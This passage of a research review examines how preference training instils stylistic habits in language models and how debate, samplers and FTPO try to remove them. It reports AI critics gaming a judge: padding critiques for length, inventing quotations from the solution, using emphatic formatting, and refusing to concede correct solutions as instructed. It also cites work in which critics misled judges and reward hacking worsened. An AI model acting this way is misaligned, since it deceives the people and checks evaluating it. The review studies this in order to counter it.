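The critic recovered 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the higher peak. Without correct answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near the peak is safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment. But training took more steps, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems.

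The debate also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. At 150 words, the critic began to use bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate. The researchers had instructed it to concede when a solution was correct, but late in training it rarely did.

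They also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in under 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and used capital letters for emphasis. When the solver was allowed to reply, accuracy recovered nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique, although the solver also used bold text and capitals in its replies. Debate therefore improved the solutions partly by moving the stylistic tricks out of them and into the debate, which users would never see.

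Other changes did not help. When the judge compared two solutions at once, the policy exploited it faster than in the baseline. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Keeping the critic fixed while the solver learned was no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Wells and others with a similar design, in which accuracy rose but the critic misled the judge and reward hacking got worse.

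Debate may work less well for style than for mathematics, where a critic can point to a wrong step that the judge can check. A critic of a condolence letter might say that its headings are out of place, but a judge that likes headings has no independent way to decide who is right. The critic would also miss repetition across answers unless the developer showed it some of the policy's earlier ones. People would still need to compare the resulting outputs, because a judge persuaded by the critic may still have poor taste.

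### Removing habits from a finished model

The most direct remedy is to remove the reward that teaches a habit, as OpenAI did with goblins. But the developer has to find that reward first, and a model that has already learned the habit will keep it. Paech and colleagues offer two ways to suppress habits in an existing model.

One way to reduce drift is to use a sampler that checks for listed patterns as the model writes. If the model produces "voice barely above a whisper", the sampler returns to the first word of the phrase, makes that word less probable and has the model choose again. A developer can set the strength so that the model still uses a listed word when it has no good alternative, such as "tapestry" in an essay on tapestry weaving. The sampler can remove every listed pattern, but backtracking cut output speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

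The other, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), trains the model to avoid unwanted patterns. Each example consists of an unfinished text, the token that would begin such a pattern, and several good alternatives. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", training makes "Elara" less likely and names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" more likely. FTPO stops widening the gap once an alternative leads the unwanted token by a set margin, and it penalises changes to the probabilities of all other tokens. DPO can also train on such examples, but it raises only one alternative at a time and keeps widening the gap after that alternative has overtaken the unwanted token.

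The table compares the two methods on Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 scored general writing quality, Claude Sonnet 4 scored long stories, and the diversity of vocabulary is relative to the original model:

| Version | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
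| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO and did much less damage. It cut listed patterns by 89% in Mistral Small 3.2 but by only 66% in Llama 3.3 70B, where the researchers had to restrict training to the output layer to avoid new repetition. DPO did poorly partly because of its settings. With β at 1.0 instead of 0.1, it did less damage but also removed fewer patterns, as expected, since a stronger KL penalty restricts both wanted and unwanted changes. Adding a supervised term, like the one that stopped Qian's essays from collapsing, might also have helped, but Paech and colleagues did not report trying it.

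No human readers assessed these results. GPT-5 gave nearly the same score after FTPO had removed most of the clichés, so it either didn't detect them or didn't penalize them. Its scores are reasonable evidence that FTPO left the writing coherent, but they can't show that the writing improved, which was the purpose of removing the clichés.

### Does the habit return in another form?

A common objection to banning a phrase is that the model will make the same rhetorical move in other words. A model that has learned to sound decisive by rejecting a weaker claim could obey a ban on "not X, but Y" by writing "Y, not X" or "rather than". Paech and colleagues used the sampler to remove the "not X, but Y" family from one model's writing, but they counted only the banned forms, so their counts would have missed any substitutes. They also cite earlier research in which models got around bans with small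 spelling changes and related words.

Counting one phrase at a time can be misleading. In the research papers that Zamaraeva and colleagues studied, "instead of" became rarer, but the combined rate of "instead of", "rather than" and "not only… but" more than tripled.

The best evidence of displacement comes from a study of rewards, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). The study trained a small Llama model by GRPO against an open reward model, with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds for each condition. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

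A length penalty can reduce hedging even if the reward model does not favour confident answers. Suppose that half of the starting model's answers are long, and that 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones contain a hedge such as "probably". If the penalty reduces the share of long answers to 27%, the share with a hedge falls from 60% to 51%, although nothing in the reward concerns hedging. Hedges also add words, so a length penalty discourages them directly. A researcher could test whether the reward model itself favours confidence by having it score hedged and unhedged answers of the same length.

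Training on human writing can also replace one set of stock phrases with another. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on teachers' comments on essays to make its feedback more varied. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the trained model's comments, compared with 27% of the human comments it had learned from. The model also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as people did, and relied on lines such as "Great start!" and "Why is this relevant?"

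Asking a model to avoid clichés is also unreliable. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that instructions against overused names, or against clichés in general, mostly left stock story openings in place. In one case, an instruction against slop raised the concentration of openings from 32.5% to 53.8%. The instruction may have made the model's writing more uniform, so this result doesn't prove that the clichés moved from one place to another.

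Displacement can be harmless when the replacements are varied. A princess in a story needs a name, but if fifty names replace "Elara", the repetition is gone. FTPO encourages this variety by raising the probability of several alternatives at once, and it left vocabulary diversity at 95% to 102% of the original level in Gemma and Mistral. Displacement is more of a problem when the function itself is unwanted. For example, a contrast with a claim that nobody made is just as empty when it is phrased differently.

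Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it or overcorrecting. The usual test scores a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and a correction fitted to such answers will pass almost automatically. But a policy trained on that reward model will write different answers, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the fixed set can distinguish a real improvement from a bias that has moved. They recommend using the corrected reward with at least two policies, through best-of-n or training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

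The same approach would work for phrases. A researcher could collect a model's answers to the same prompts before and after a ban on "not X, but Y". People would then mark every contrast, however it was worded, and note whether the context called for it. If the banned form fell by 10 uses per 10,000 words and other contrasts rose by 8, then other contrasts would have replaced 80% of the lost uses. Readers could also compare sets of twenty answers from each version. They might still prefer the new version if its contrasts took many forms, or find it just as tiresome if most of them used "rather than".
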